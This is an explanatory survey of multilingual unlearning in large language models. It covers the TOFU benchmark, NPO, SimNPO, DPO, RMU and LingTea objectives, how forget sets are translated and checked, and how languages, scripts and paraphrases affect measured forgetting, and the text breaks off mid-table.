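# Multilingual unlearning and translated forget sets

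## Unlearning, forget sets and the problem of several languages

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For a large language model, the data might be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for building a weapon. Much of the motive comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, interpret this right as covering data held inside a model. Most unlearning research has dealt only with English, but a model that no longer gives a fact in English may still give it in Russian or Hausa.

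The basic terms of unlearning are the same for one language or several. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model trained on a dataset and splits that dataset into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the rest, which the model should still answer as before. The ideal result is a model trained only on the retain set, which papers call the retain-only model, the retrained model or the oracle.

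Training the retain-only model from scratch would solve the problem, but doing so for every deletion request takes far too much computing. Unlearning methods instead give the existing model a short extra round of training. Researchers still use the retain-only model as a baseline in experiments, where they add the facts themselves in a small training stage that takes little computing to repeat without the forget set. The baseline also shows that the target score on the forgotten facts is rarely zero, since a model that has never heard of a novelist can still guess the novelist's genre.

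### TOFU: 200 authors who do not exist

Most of the multilingual experiments build on one English benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 about each of 200 invented authors, such as the historical novelist Carmen Montenegro. With less specific prompts, GPT-4 produced authors born around 1975 whose books had "echoes" and "whispers" in their titles, so Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, awards and parents' jobs in the prompt.

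The experiment then runs in two stages. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small dataset, first teaches a model about all 200 authors. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, this raised the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. Unlearning must then remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits) without affecting the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning data. In multilingual work, this also lets the experimenter choose which languages the model learns the facts in, which isn't possible for real people mentioned throughout a web-scale training corpus.

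TOFU has two main scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model. For each forget question, it computes the ratio of the probability of wrong answers ("Romance") to that of a reworded right answer ("Historical Fiction"), then tests whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. The score is the p-value of that test, so higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retain set, real authors and general world facts.

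Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) objected that the TOFU benchmark reuses its training questions for evaluation. *OpenUnlearning*, their shared software framework for unlearning tests, uses paraphrased questions instead and supplies newer Llama 3 models as starting points.

### The training objectives

Nearly all the methods fit one template, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

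$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ the forget and retain sets. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the model's probability of answering $x$ with $y$. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

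Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and has no retain term:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Minimising this pushes the probability of the right answer towards zero, but the logarithm has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the updates stay about as large after the model has lost the answer, so the weights keep drifting. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general ability and outputs gibberish.

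Gradient difference adds the retain set back:

$$L_{GD} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The second term slows the damage, but the first still has no lower bound.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, supplies one:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

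The reference model $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model before unlearning. NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the frozen copy. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have little further effect on it. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

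SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$L_{SimNPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\gamma$ a margin, normally 0. Their complaint about NPO is that it measures progress only by distance from the old model, and so wastes effort on answers that were easy to remove. On TOFU it did worse on the shorter half of the forget answers (forget quality 0.58) than on the longer half (0.81). SimNPO puts more of its early effort into short answers.

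Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer one reply over another. For unlearning, the preferred reply $y^+$ is some version of "I don't know" and the rejected reply $y^-$ is the true answer:

$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

The result is a fluent refusal, which is pleasant for users but makes unlearning harder to measure, since a model can decline to answer and still hold the information. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable on TOFU and trained the model on "I don't know" replies instead. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO as its main method, with a retain term that penalises drift from the fine-tuned model.

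Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations rather than its answer probabilities. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes how training at one chosen layer pushes the activations for forget examples towards a random direction and keeps those for retain examples close to their original values. The method grew out of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project on removing hazardous knowledge. An early version from that project took its direction from the difference between prompts calling the model a novice and prompts calling it an expert.

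Fan and colleagues compared several of these methods for making a Llama-2-7B chat model forget 10 of the 200 authors. Learning, unlearning and questioning were all in English. "Retain recall" is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on the retain set.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Retain recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
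| Retain-only model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" training | below 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO looks nearly perfect in the first two columns, but the third shows that recall of the authors it was supposed to keep fell by almost half. The utility average hides this drop because several scores on real authors and world facts rose slightly. Dorna and colleagues also ranked SimNPO first of eight methods, with reservations about the ranking procedure, while *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that it often drifts far from the original model and loses a great deal of utility, even with a retain term. The drop in recall makes these two verdicts easier to reconcile.

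### Adding languages

A multilingual experiment has three language settings. The learning language is the one in which the model met the fact. The unlearning language is the language of the forget examples. The query language is the language of the question afterwards. Xiang and colleagues vary all three independently, and their objective averages the familiar two-part loss over the set $\mathcal{L}_{unl}$ of unlearning languages:

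$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_{unl}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_{unl}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_f^{\ell}}\big[J_{forget}\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r^{\ell}}\big[J_{retain}\big]\Big)$$

With one language, this is the same template as before. Each further language needs its own forget and retain examples and counts equally in the average. A translated forget set provides the forget examples by translating each item into every language. Choi and colleagues introduced multilingual unlearning in 2024 after finding that English-only unlearning left the knowledge largely intact in other languages. They define success as forgetting the parallel forget items and keeping the parallel retain items in every language.

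The problem is more than a matter of repetition because facts spread between languages during learning. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this cross-linguistic spread in *μ²-Bench*. They separate direct acquisition, where the training data stated the fact in a given language, from indirect acquisition, where the model can produce the fact in that language without having seen it there.

Facts that a model learns in one language spread to others, but much less when the answer also changes language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught facts to three model families in one language at a time, using 27 learning languages, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average gain was 0.82 in the learning language, 0.47 when only the question switched to another language, and 0.09 when both question and answer switched.

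So the model often understands the foreign question but fails to put the answer into the foreign language. Xiang and colleagues found the same problem when they taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, about the TOFU authors in English. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 on how closely their meaning matched the correct answers. Its answers to German questions scored 11. Telling the model to reply to those questions in English raised the score by 61 points.

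A model may learn a fact in one language, with only some of that knowledge transferring to other languages, or it may learn the fact in several languages directly. Papers often fail to distinguish these two cases. Xiang and colleagues tested both and found that English-only unlearning had very different results. When Qwen had learned the facts only in English, it scored 93 in English, 14 in Chinese and 15 in Russian, and unlearning in English reduced these scores to 3, 10 and 6. When it had learned them in all three languages, it scored 97, 97 and 87, and unlearning in English reduced these scores to 4, 88 and 83.

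A low Chinese score after English unlearning doesn't by itself show that unlearning removed anything in Chinese, because the model may have known little in Chinese to begin with. The term "held-out language" can cause the same confusion. It means a language without forget examples, but in the design of Hwang and colleagues the model also never learned the facts in that language, while in other designs it may have. One remedy is to report residual access, as Skow and colleagues do. This is the share of the gap between the fine-tuned and the retain-only model that remains after unlearning, where 0 means the knowledge was removed and 1 means it was untouched.

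### One author in three languages

Suppose a model has learned about Carmen Montenegro in English, Chinese and Russian, and someone asks the developer to remove her. The developer can translate her forget examples into all three languages, use one pivot language and hope that forgetting spreads to the others, or choose a few languages. Xiang and colleagues tested each option on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below show what the model could still answer, averaged over five random draws of two forget authors each.

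| Forget examples in | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 | 87 |
| English | 4 | 88 | 83 |
| English and Chinese | 0 | 5 | 71 |
| English and Russian | 1 | 77 | 3 |
| Chinese and Russian | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 2 |

English fails as a pivot here. A user who asks about Montenegro's genre in Chinese still has a good chance of getting the answer "historical fiction". A pivot works better when it is also the only language the model learned the facts in, but a developer who guesses that language wrong gains very little. After English-only learning, unlearning in Russian lowered the English score only from 93 to 80.

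Translating everything works, but it has drawbacks. Montenegro's 20 questions become 60 in three languages, and would become 3,480 in the 174 language and script combinations that Skow and colleagues test. That total covers only one author and excludes the translated retain set. Parallel forget examples often do not exist, and Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in all languages did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages.

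The remaining option is to translate the forget set into only a few languages. In the table, unlearning in any two of the learning languages left the third with most of its score, so skipping a learning language is a poor way to save money. Skipping looks more promising for languages in which the model's knowledge only spread from others. The same model had no training data on the authors in German and scored 19 there. English forget examples lowered that score to 16, and examples in all three learning languages lowered it to 6.

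## How forget sets are translated and checked

Most forget examples and test questions in other languages are translated from English, so translation errors affect the scores. A garbled question can make a fact look forgotten, and a question that gives away its answer can make it look as if unlearning failed.

### Sources of parallel text

The earliest experiments used existing parallel corpora. Choi and colleagues took sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark that covers 206 languages, and factual items from BMLAMA-53, which covers 53. To suit the models they were testing, they kept ten languages from FLORES-200 and nine from BMLAMA-53, and they picked 32 items from each corpus for the models to forget. Neither corpus contains private or copyrighted material. Choi and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that good parallel data is rare, especially in any one domain, and that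 unlearning one sequence of words should work much like unlearning another.

A bigger weakness is that nobody deliberately trained the models on these sentences. It is therefore unknown which languages the models learned them in, and there is no model trained only on the retain set to compare with. Before unlearning, the open multilingual model BLOOM-3B correctly predicted 35.8% of next tokens in the English forget sentences and 36.6% in the English test sentences. The test sentences are the same kind of text, so the model had little specific memory of the forget set to remove.

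Translating TOFU avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses which languages the model learns the facts in. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) translates TOFU into nine more languages with Google Translate. Xiang and colleagues translated it into four with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) adds versions in Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, plus Chinese and Hindi in Roman letters.

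Forget sets with human translations are scarcer than machine-translated ones. Skow and colleagues built an unlearning task from LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), a collection of texts for developing language technology for languages with little data. Their set has 100 news documents with human translations in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. It can be used to check results obtained with data about invented authors and machine translation. Choosing unlearning languages carefully helped less on this set.

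Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, say that results are hard to compare because every group uses different datasets and metrics. They also object that FLORES-200 and BMLAMA-53 aren't about personal data. They plan to build a dataset of real facts and invented personal details, and to have human annotators cover 1,000 samples per language. The starting languages include Czech and Slovak, whose speakers understand each other, and Greek, which has its own script.

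### μ²-Bench: translating the values first

Hwang and colleagues wrote new English data instead of translating TOFU. A program generated 250 random names and gave each invented person 20 attributes, such as a birth month, a biggest fear and a favourite childhood toy, with values from fixed lists. The researchers preferred attributes whose values share few letters across languages, because if a word is nearly the same in English and Spanish, a correct Spanish answer is weak evidence that the fact itself has spread across languages. The lists still include some similar words, such as "guitar" and "melon".

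Templates turned each attribute into a question and an answer. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, tidied the wording, and human annotators reviewed it. Translation of the resulting 5,000 facts then went as follows:

1. GPT-5.4-mini translates each value on its own. Google Translate turns it back into English, and GPT-5.4-mini compares the result with the original value. A mismatch sends the value round again.
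2. The researchers attach an English definition to each value. The one for "March" says that it is the third month of the year, so that the model doesn't translate the word for walking in step.
3. GPT-5.4-mini receives the English question and answer along with the translated values and the definitions, and translates the pair.
4. Google Translate turns the pair back into English. GPT-5.4-mini checks the meaning and revises the translation until it judges the two versions equivalent.
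5. Human annotators compare the back-translation with the original and fix what the model missed. The corrected pairs go through the checks again until no mismatches remain.

This produced 60,000 question-answer pairs in English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans, Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Korean, Urdu, Greek, Macedonian and Thai.

The annotators found serious errors. One Chinese question should have asked for Christopher Davis's biggest fear, which was death, but it asked for his biggest fear of death and so included the answer.

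Another of their examples shows the limits of the method. In a German sentence, Matthew Moore's favourite childhood toy was *der Drachen*, which was translated back into English as "the dragon". Hwang and colleagues list the word as ambiguous, meaning both "dragon" and "whistle". But *der Drachen* is the ordinary German for a kite, which is one of the toys on the list, and a dragon is *der Drache*. The German was therefore probably right and the back-translation wrong.

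The annotators judged the translations by reading them after a translation system had turned them back into English. Native speakers did not check the text in the target languages. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that awkward grammar and unnatural phrasing may remain, since a translation system can turn a clumsy sentence into smooth English.

### Screening 174 languages

Finding native speakers is harder still for the 174 language and script combinations that Skow and colleagues cover. They began by comparing nine language models with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from Meta. For each English TOFU pair, GPT-5.4 chose the better of two unlabeled translations, one from a language model and one from NLLB-200. GPT-5.2-chat won 94.8% of these comparisons on average over 40 languages, and even the weakest language model won 82.4%.

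The judge and the winner, GPT-5.2-chat, are both OpenAI models, so the judging may have been biased in the winner's favor. Such a bias can't explain the whole gap, since DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, also beat NLLB-200 in 88.9% of their comparisons. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.2-chat's lead was widest for fluency (2.47 points) and narrowest for names and numbers (1.04).

Skow and colleagues also screened the translations with automatic measures because, as they point out, a translation that beats NLLB-200's can still be poor. The COMETKiwi model estimates quality from the source and the translation, without a reference translation. For the back-translation measures, they used NLLB-200 to translate the text back into English. They then used chrF++ to measure the overlap in characters and words with the original, and an embedding model to compare the meanings.

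| Measure | A language gets a flag if the score is | Languages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | below 0.301 | 0 |
| COMETKiwi, difference from NLLB-200 | below −0.062 | 1 |
| Back-translation, chrF++ | below 42.8 | 4 |
| Back-translation, similarity of meaning | below 0.789 | 7 |
| Failed or malformed pairs | above 50% | 19 |

The first four cutoffs come from the formula

$$\text{cutoff} = \text{median} - 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

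where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a language's score from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution.

Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian were outliers on at least two of the first four measures. Central Kanuri in Arabic script, Jingpho and Southwestern Dinka were outliers on one. Of the 161 languages in the published tally, 152 had no issues. Skow and colleagues excluded only the first four languages from fine-tuning and kept them among the 174 used for testing.

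This screen is lenient because it excludes only languages that score much worse than the rest. The median COMETKiwi score was 0.768, and a language could score less than half of that and still pass. The screen also relies on NLLB-200, the system that did worse in the comparison. If NLLB-200 handles a language badly, a good translation can fail both back-translation measures, which is enough to exclude the language. That might explain why Tosk Albanian, the basis of standard Albanian, was excluded along with three African languages that have very little training data.

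A later filter gives some protection against bad translations. In several analyses, Skow and colleagues count a language only if the fine-tuned model gives the right answers a probability of at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 more than the retain-only model does. A language with garbled translations will usually fail this test and be excluded, rather than be mistaken for a case of successful forgetting.

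### How errors distort the scores

Names are a particular risk in TOFU, because the author's name is often the only clue to which fact a question is about. Farashah and colleagues asked native speakers to check 100 samples per language and reported only minor points of style. But in the paper's examples, the surname of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti becomes "Al-Koweïtien" in a French question and "al-Kuwait" in an Indonesian one. A reader checking for meaning could easily let both pass. The model may not link each version to the same person equally well, in which case the effect of a changed name would look like poor transfer between languages.

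Translated answers also differ in length and precision. If the translation of "historical fiction" is closer to "fiction", the answer becomes easier to guess. Length matters because the usual score is $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, the probability of the answer $a$ to question $q$, averaged over its $|a|$ tokens. Models split text in some scripts into many more tokens than others, which can raise the score because the later pieces of a word are easy to predict given the first ones.

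That is probably why the retain-only model of Farashah and colleagues, which had never seen the forget authors, gave the Hindi answers about them a score of 0.31, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 in the other nine languages. A score of 0.31 therefore means no knowledge of these authors in Hindi but a fair amount in English.

One of their results shows how much this can matter. They taught a model the facts in all ten languages and unlearned them in Russian, using gradient difference with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. The Hindi score fell from 0.98 to 0.48. As a simple ratio, about half of the score remains. Measured as residual access, it is a quarter:

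$$\frac{0.48-0.31}{0.98-0.31}\approx 0.25$$

Outright mistranslations can make unlearning look less or more effective than it was. If the question contains the answer, as in the Chinese example, the model keeps answering correctly and unlearning seems to have failed. If the reference answer is wrong only in the test data, a correct reply is marked wrong and the model seems to have forgotten. Scoring the same items before unlearning reveals this second error, because the fine-tuned model fails them too.

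An error in the training data is harder to find. Suppose a model learns in English that Moore's toy was a kite, and in German that it was a dragon. Before unlearning, its answers match the training data in both languages. But these are two different facts, so unlearning the kite would do little to make the model forget the dragon. The experimenter would record this as a failure of forgetting to transfer between languages.

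It is also hard to tell whether a low score in a language comes from poor translation or from a model that is weak in that language. Before any unlearning, Farashah and colleagues' model had a utility score of 0.58 in English and 0.39 in Hindi. They could not determine how much of English's lead came from the dataset having been written in English originally.

### Parallel wording and paraphrases

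Machine translation from a single English source produces sentences that match closely across languages. Information about real people rarely matches this closely, since a Russian newspaper and an English encyclopedia would describe the same author in different words. Xiang and colleagues still treat close parallelism as a useful control. If the German question were vaguer or more complicated than the Chinese one, nobody could tell whether a difference in forgetting came from the language or the wording. They add that some sensitive documents do exist in closely parallel versions.

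Results from paraphrases within English support their concern. Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword the 4,000 TOFU questions in 25 ways, including a control that leaves the wording unchanged, which produced 52,916 paraphrases. After unlearning, the model assigned the right answer a probability of 0.827 when a request for the full name of an author born in Baku began with "Tell me", and 0.621 when the request was reordered to begin with "What is".

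To rank the types, they compared pairs of paraphrases of the same question and counted which one gave the right answer the higher probability.

| Type of paraphrase | Share of comparisons won before unlearning | After unlearning with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Different arrangement of clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Different sentence form, such as a command for a question | 53.7% | 58.1% |
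| Synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Different word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Changing the modal verb left the most access in all three model families. These questions were already the easiest before unlearning, and their lead shrank afterward, so the result doesn't show that unlearning misses them. There are also only 28 of them. Commands and rearranged clauses are better evidence of a gap in unlearning because they rose relative to the other types, though only by about four points.

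Wording affects the score even within one language, which is a good reason to keep the wording constant when comparing languages. But a test with parallel wording may overstate how well unlearning works when users ask in their own words.

### One language in two scripts

Hindi speakers write in both Devanagari, the native script, and Roman letters. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions in one script, then tested with questions in both. They kept the answers in Devanagari.

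One example question asks which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. After unlearning with romanized questions, the probability of the right answer to the romanized version fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Devanagari, the native script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

The full experiment had 16 runs of 100 training updates each, covering two model families, two unlearning methods, two random seeds and both scripts for the forget questions. The researchers measured the matched-form advantage, which is how much more the answer's negative log-likelihood rises when the forget questions and test questions share a script than when they don't. A value of zero would mean matching the scripts made no difference.

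| Method | Matched-form advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 6.05 | 5.83 to 6.27 |
| RMU | 8.26 | 7.66 to 8.80 |

These effects are large. The scale is logarithmic, so 6.05 corresponds to a factor of about 420 in the answer's likelihood, and 8.26 to a factor of nearly 3,900. Skow and colleagues also report weak removal in the other direction, from Devanagari to Roman letters. They conclude that the methods suppress particular forms of the question and leave the underlying meaning accessible. But the advantage is averaged over both directions, so it doesn't show whether one is worse.

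Lizzo and Heck found a milder version of the problem with a different method, which removes directions linked to the forget task from the model's weights. Unlearning in romanized Hindi carried over to Devanagari better than unlearning in English did, but a gap remained. Chinese characters and pinyin, the standard romanization of Chinese, showed a similar pattern. At least with this method, a shared language helps unlearning carry over between scripts but doesn't guarantee it.

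This undermines the claim that translating a forget set into Hindi "covers Hindi". The translation covers only the script it uses, and the paraphrase results suggest that it covers some wordings in that script better than others. Skow and colleagues count combinations of language and script, which is more accurate than counting languages. However, their 174 combinations include Hindi only in Devanagari and Serbian only in Cyrillic, though Serbs also use the Latin alphabet. The romanized questions in the Hindi experiment follow a scholarly system with accents, as in "Mujhē batāiē". People texting in Hindi usually type something closer to "mujhe bataiye", which the experiment did not test.

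## Unlearning in many languages at once with a confidence-weighted loss: LingTea

In June 2024, Choi and colleagues proposed LingTea, the first unlearning method designed for several languages. It covers all the languages in one training run and preserves performance on the retain set with a loss that depends on how well the original model predicted each text.

Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on XGLM and BLOOM, which are now mostly of historical interest. They used a small and a larger version of each, with about 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, because they lacked the hardware for 7 billion or more. *On the Analysis of Cross-Lingual Prompt Tuning for Decoder-based Multilingual Model* (2023) reports that XGLM was trained on 500 billion tokens in 30 languages. *BLOOM* (2022) describes 1.61 terabytes of training text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Both models were trained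 on far more English than anything else. XGLM's data had 3,324 GB of English and 0.35 GB of Basque, and BLOOM's had 485 GB of English and 0.24 GB of Swahili. Hwang and colleagues retested LingTea in 2026 on models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, where it came first in 58 of 84 comparisons on the learning languages.

### What happened after English-only unlearning

To illustrate the problem, Choi and colleagues imagine someone asking a model for the conversation between the fox and the Little Prince. After English-only unlearning, the model declines in English but recites the passage in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic.

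Their first experiment tested this idea on BLOOM. They unlearned text in English only and then measured how well the model predicted the same text in ten languages. The scores barely fell outside English. This was the first evidence that unlearning text in one language may not remove it in others.

The score was memorization accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct:

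$$MA(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\big\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot|x_{<t})=x_t\big\}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text $x$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. A model that guesses 7 of 20 tokens correctly scores 35%. Despite its name, the measure doesn't separate memorization from general language skill, because a model that is good at French will correctly guess many tokens of a French sentence it has never seen. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), where the measure comes from, notes that it can also be seen as plain accuracy.

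Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, dealt with this by comparing the score with the average on unseen text. They count a text as forgotten once its memorization accuracy and the model's likelihood of reproducing it word for word from its opening are both no higher than the averages for unseen text. Their forget texts came from a collection of passages known to be easy to extract from models trained on them.

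The sentences in the LingTea experiments come from FLORES-200, a set of 3,001 sentences taken from English-language Wikimedia projects and translated by professionals (*No Language Left Behind*, 2022). If BLOOM's training data included any of these sentences, they were most likely in English. Yet even in English, the forget set already met the memorization half of Jang and colleagues' standard in all four models before any unlearning.

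The English-only experiment mainly shows that making BLOOM worse at some English sentences leaves its predictions for the French or Swahili versions almost intact. It is weaker evidence about whether unlearning a memorized fact in English also removes it in other languages. But Xiang and colleagues got a similar result with invented authors whom the model had learned about in three languages, though they also found that transfer depends on how closely the languages are related, which scripts they use and how dominant they were in pre-training.

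### Building the loss

LingTea starts from the ordinary language modeling loss, averaged over the tokens of a text:

$$L_{LM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x_t|x_{<t})}$$

LingTea uses gradient ascent on forget texts, a method Jang and colleagues introduced for language models. It reverses the sign of the language-modeling loss, so $L_f=-L_{LM}$. Because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, LingTea also needs a retain loss.

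One option is to keep the model's predictions on retain texts close to those of a frozen copy of the original, called the teacher. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$L_{LT}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x_{<t})\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the teacher's weights. This works well if the teacher is good at the language. BLOOM had seen so little Swahili that copying its predictions would mostly preserve its mistakes. In such cases, Choi and colleagues argue, the model does better to learn from the text itself, which means using $L_{LM}$ on the retain set. LingTea mixes the two:

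$$L_r=\kappa\,L_{LT}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{LM},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{\theta_0}(x_t|x_{<t})$$

The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the teacher gave to the tokens of this text. (The published formula has a dot in place of $x_t$, but only the probability of the actual token fits the description of $\kappa$ as the teacher's confidence in the text.) The full objective is $L=L_f+\lambda L_r$, and $\lambda=1$ worked best for all four models.

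As an invented example, suppose that partway through unlearning, two retain texts each have a distance from the teacher of 0.2 and an ordinary language modeling loss of 2.0. The teacher's confidence was high for one text ($\kappa=0.6$) and low for the other ($\kappa=0.1$).

$$0.6\times0.2+0.4\times2.0=0.92$$

$$0.1\times0.2+0.9\times2.0=1.82$$

Nearly all of the retain loss on the second text comes from predicting the actual words, while staying close to the teacher has more influence on the first.

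Another way to write the loss makes its effect clearer. Apart from a constant, $L_r$ trains the model towards a blended target, which for each possible next token $v$ is

$$q_t(v)=\kappa\,p_{\theta_0}(v|x_{<t})+(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{1}\{v=x_t\}$$

Suppose the teacher gave the correct next word a probability of 0.3. The target is then 0.58 with $\kappa=0.6$ and 0.93 with $\kappa=0.1$, both well above 0.3. The retain term therefore keeps teaching the model the retain texts as well as preserving what it has already learned, and the teaching is strongest where the teacher gave the correct word the lowest probability.

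### What the weight does not do

LingTea computes the weight $\kappa$ for each text rather than setting one for each language, so an easy Swahili sentence can get a higher value than an English sentence full of rare names. The paper's abstract refers to "language-dependent weights", but the weights differ between languages only because the teacher tends to be less confident in some of them. Lizzo and Heck describe the method as adding language-specific adapters, which are small extra modules in a model, but LingTea doesn't use any.

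The weight also has no effect on the forget loss, so gradient ascent on a forget text is equally strong in every language, regardless of how well the model knew the text in that language. Skow and colleagues later put language weights on the forget loss instead.

Choi and colleagues say that their scheme gives fine control over individual tokens. But in their formula, $\kappa$ is an average over the whole text, so a rare name and a common preposition in the same sentence get the same weight.

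### One random language at a time

The simplest way to unlearn in ten languages is to do it ten times. If one run costs $C$, then $Z$ languages cost $Z\times C$. LingTea instead draws languages at random during training and takes the forget and retain texts in the language drawn. If every language is equally likely, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla L^{z}\big]=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\nabla L^{z}$$

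where $L^z$ is the loss in language $z$. On average, this is the same as training on all the languages together, but each step handles only one batch of 32 texts, however many languages there are.

The idea came from research on model editing, which changes single facts in a model. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) found that when editors were trained in one language, their edits transferred only partly to other languages, and that training them across all the languages narrowed the gap.

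LingTea also alternates between forget and retain updates instead of adding the two losses in each step. The alternation comes from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), where forget updates alone damaged an image classifier's performance on the data it should have kept.

Choi and colleagues say that LingTea takes about as long as unlearning a single language, but they report no running times. The claim holds if a run over ten languages needs about as many steps as a run over one, in which case each language gets only a tenth of the updates. Even then, LingTea would reduce only computing time, because it still needs every forget and retain text in every language. In the ten-language experiments, that meant 320 forget texts and between 960 and 1,280 retain texts, depending on the model.

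### Results on sentences

The main experiment used 32 forget sentences in ten languages. Besides English, these were French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese, which are high-resource (the models had seen plenty of text in them), and Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili, which are low-resource. All ten were both unlearning and query languages, so none was held out. Nobody knows which of them, if any, were learning languages for these sentences.

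Choi and colleagues compared LingTea with two other methods, which drew languages at random in the same way. One was gradient difference, listed below as gradient ascent with retain training. The other, based on task vectors, fine-tuned one copy of the model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then subtracted the first change in weights from the original model and added the second. Choi and colleagues looked for settings that lowered memorization accuracy on the forget set as far as possible while keeping the model's predictions on separate validation sentences close to the original model's. They averaged each result over three random seeds.

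For BLOOM-3B, memorization accuracy came out as follows, in percent. The 1,012 test sentences show what the model should have kept.

| Method | Forget: English | Forget: high-resource | Forget: low-resource | Test: English | Test: high-resource | Test: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
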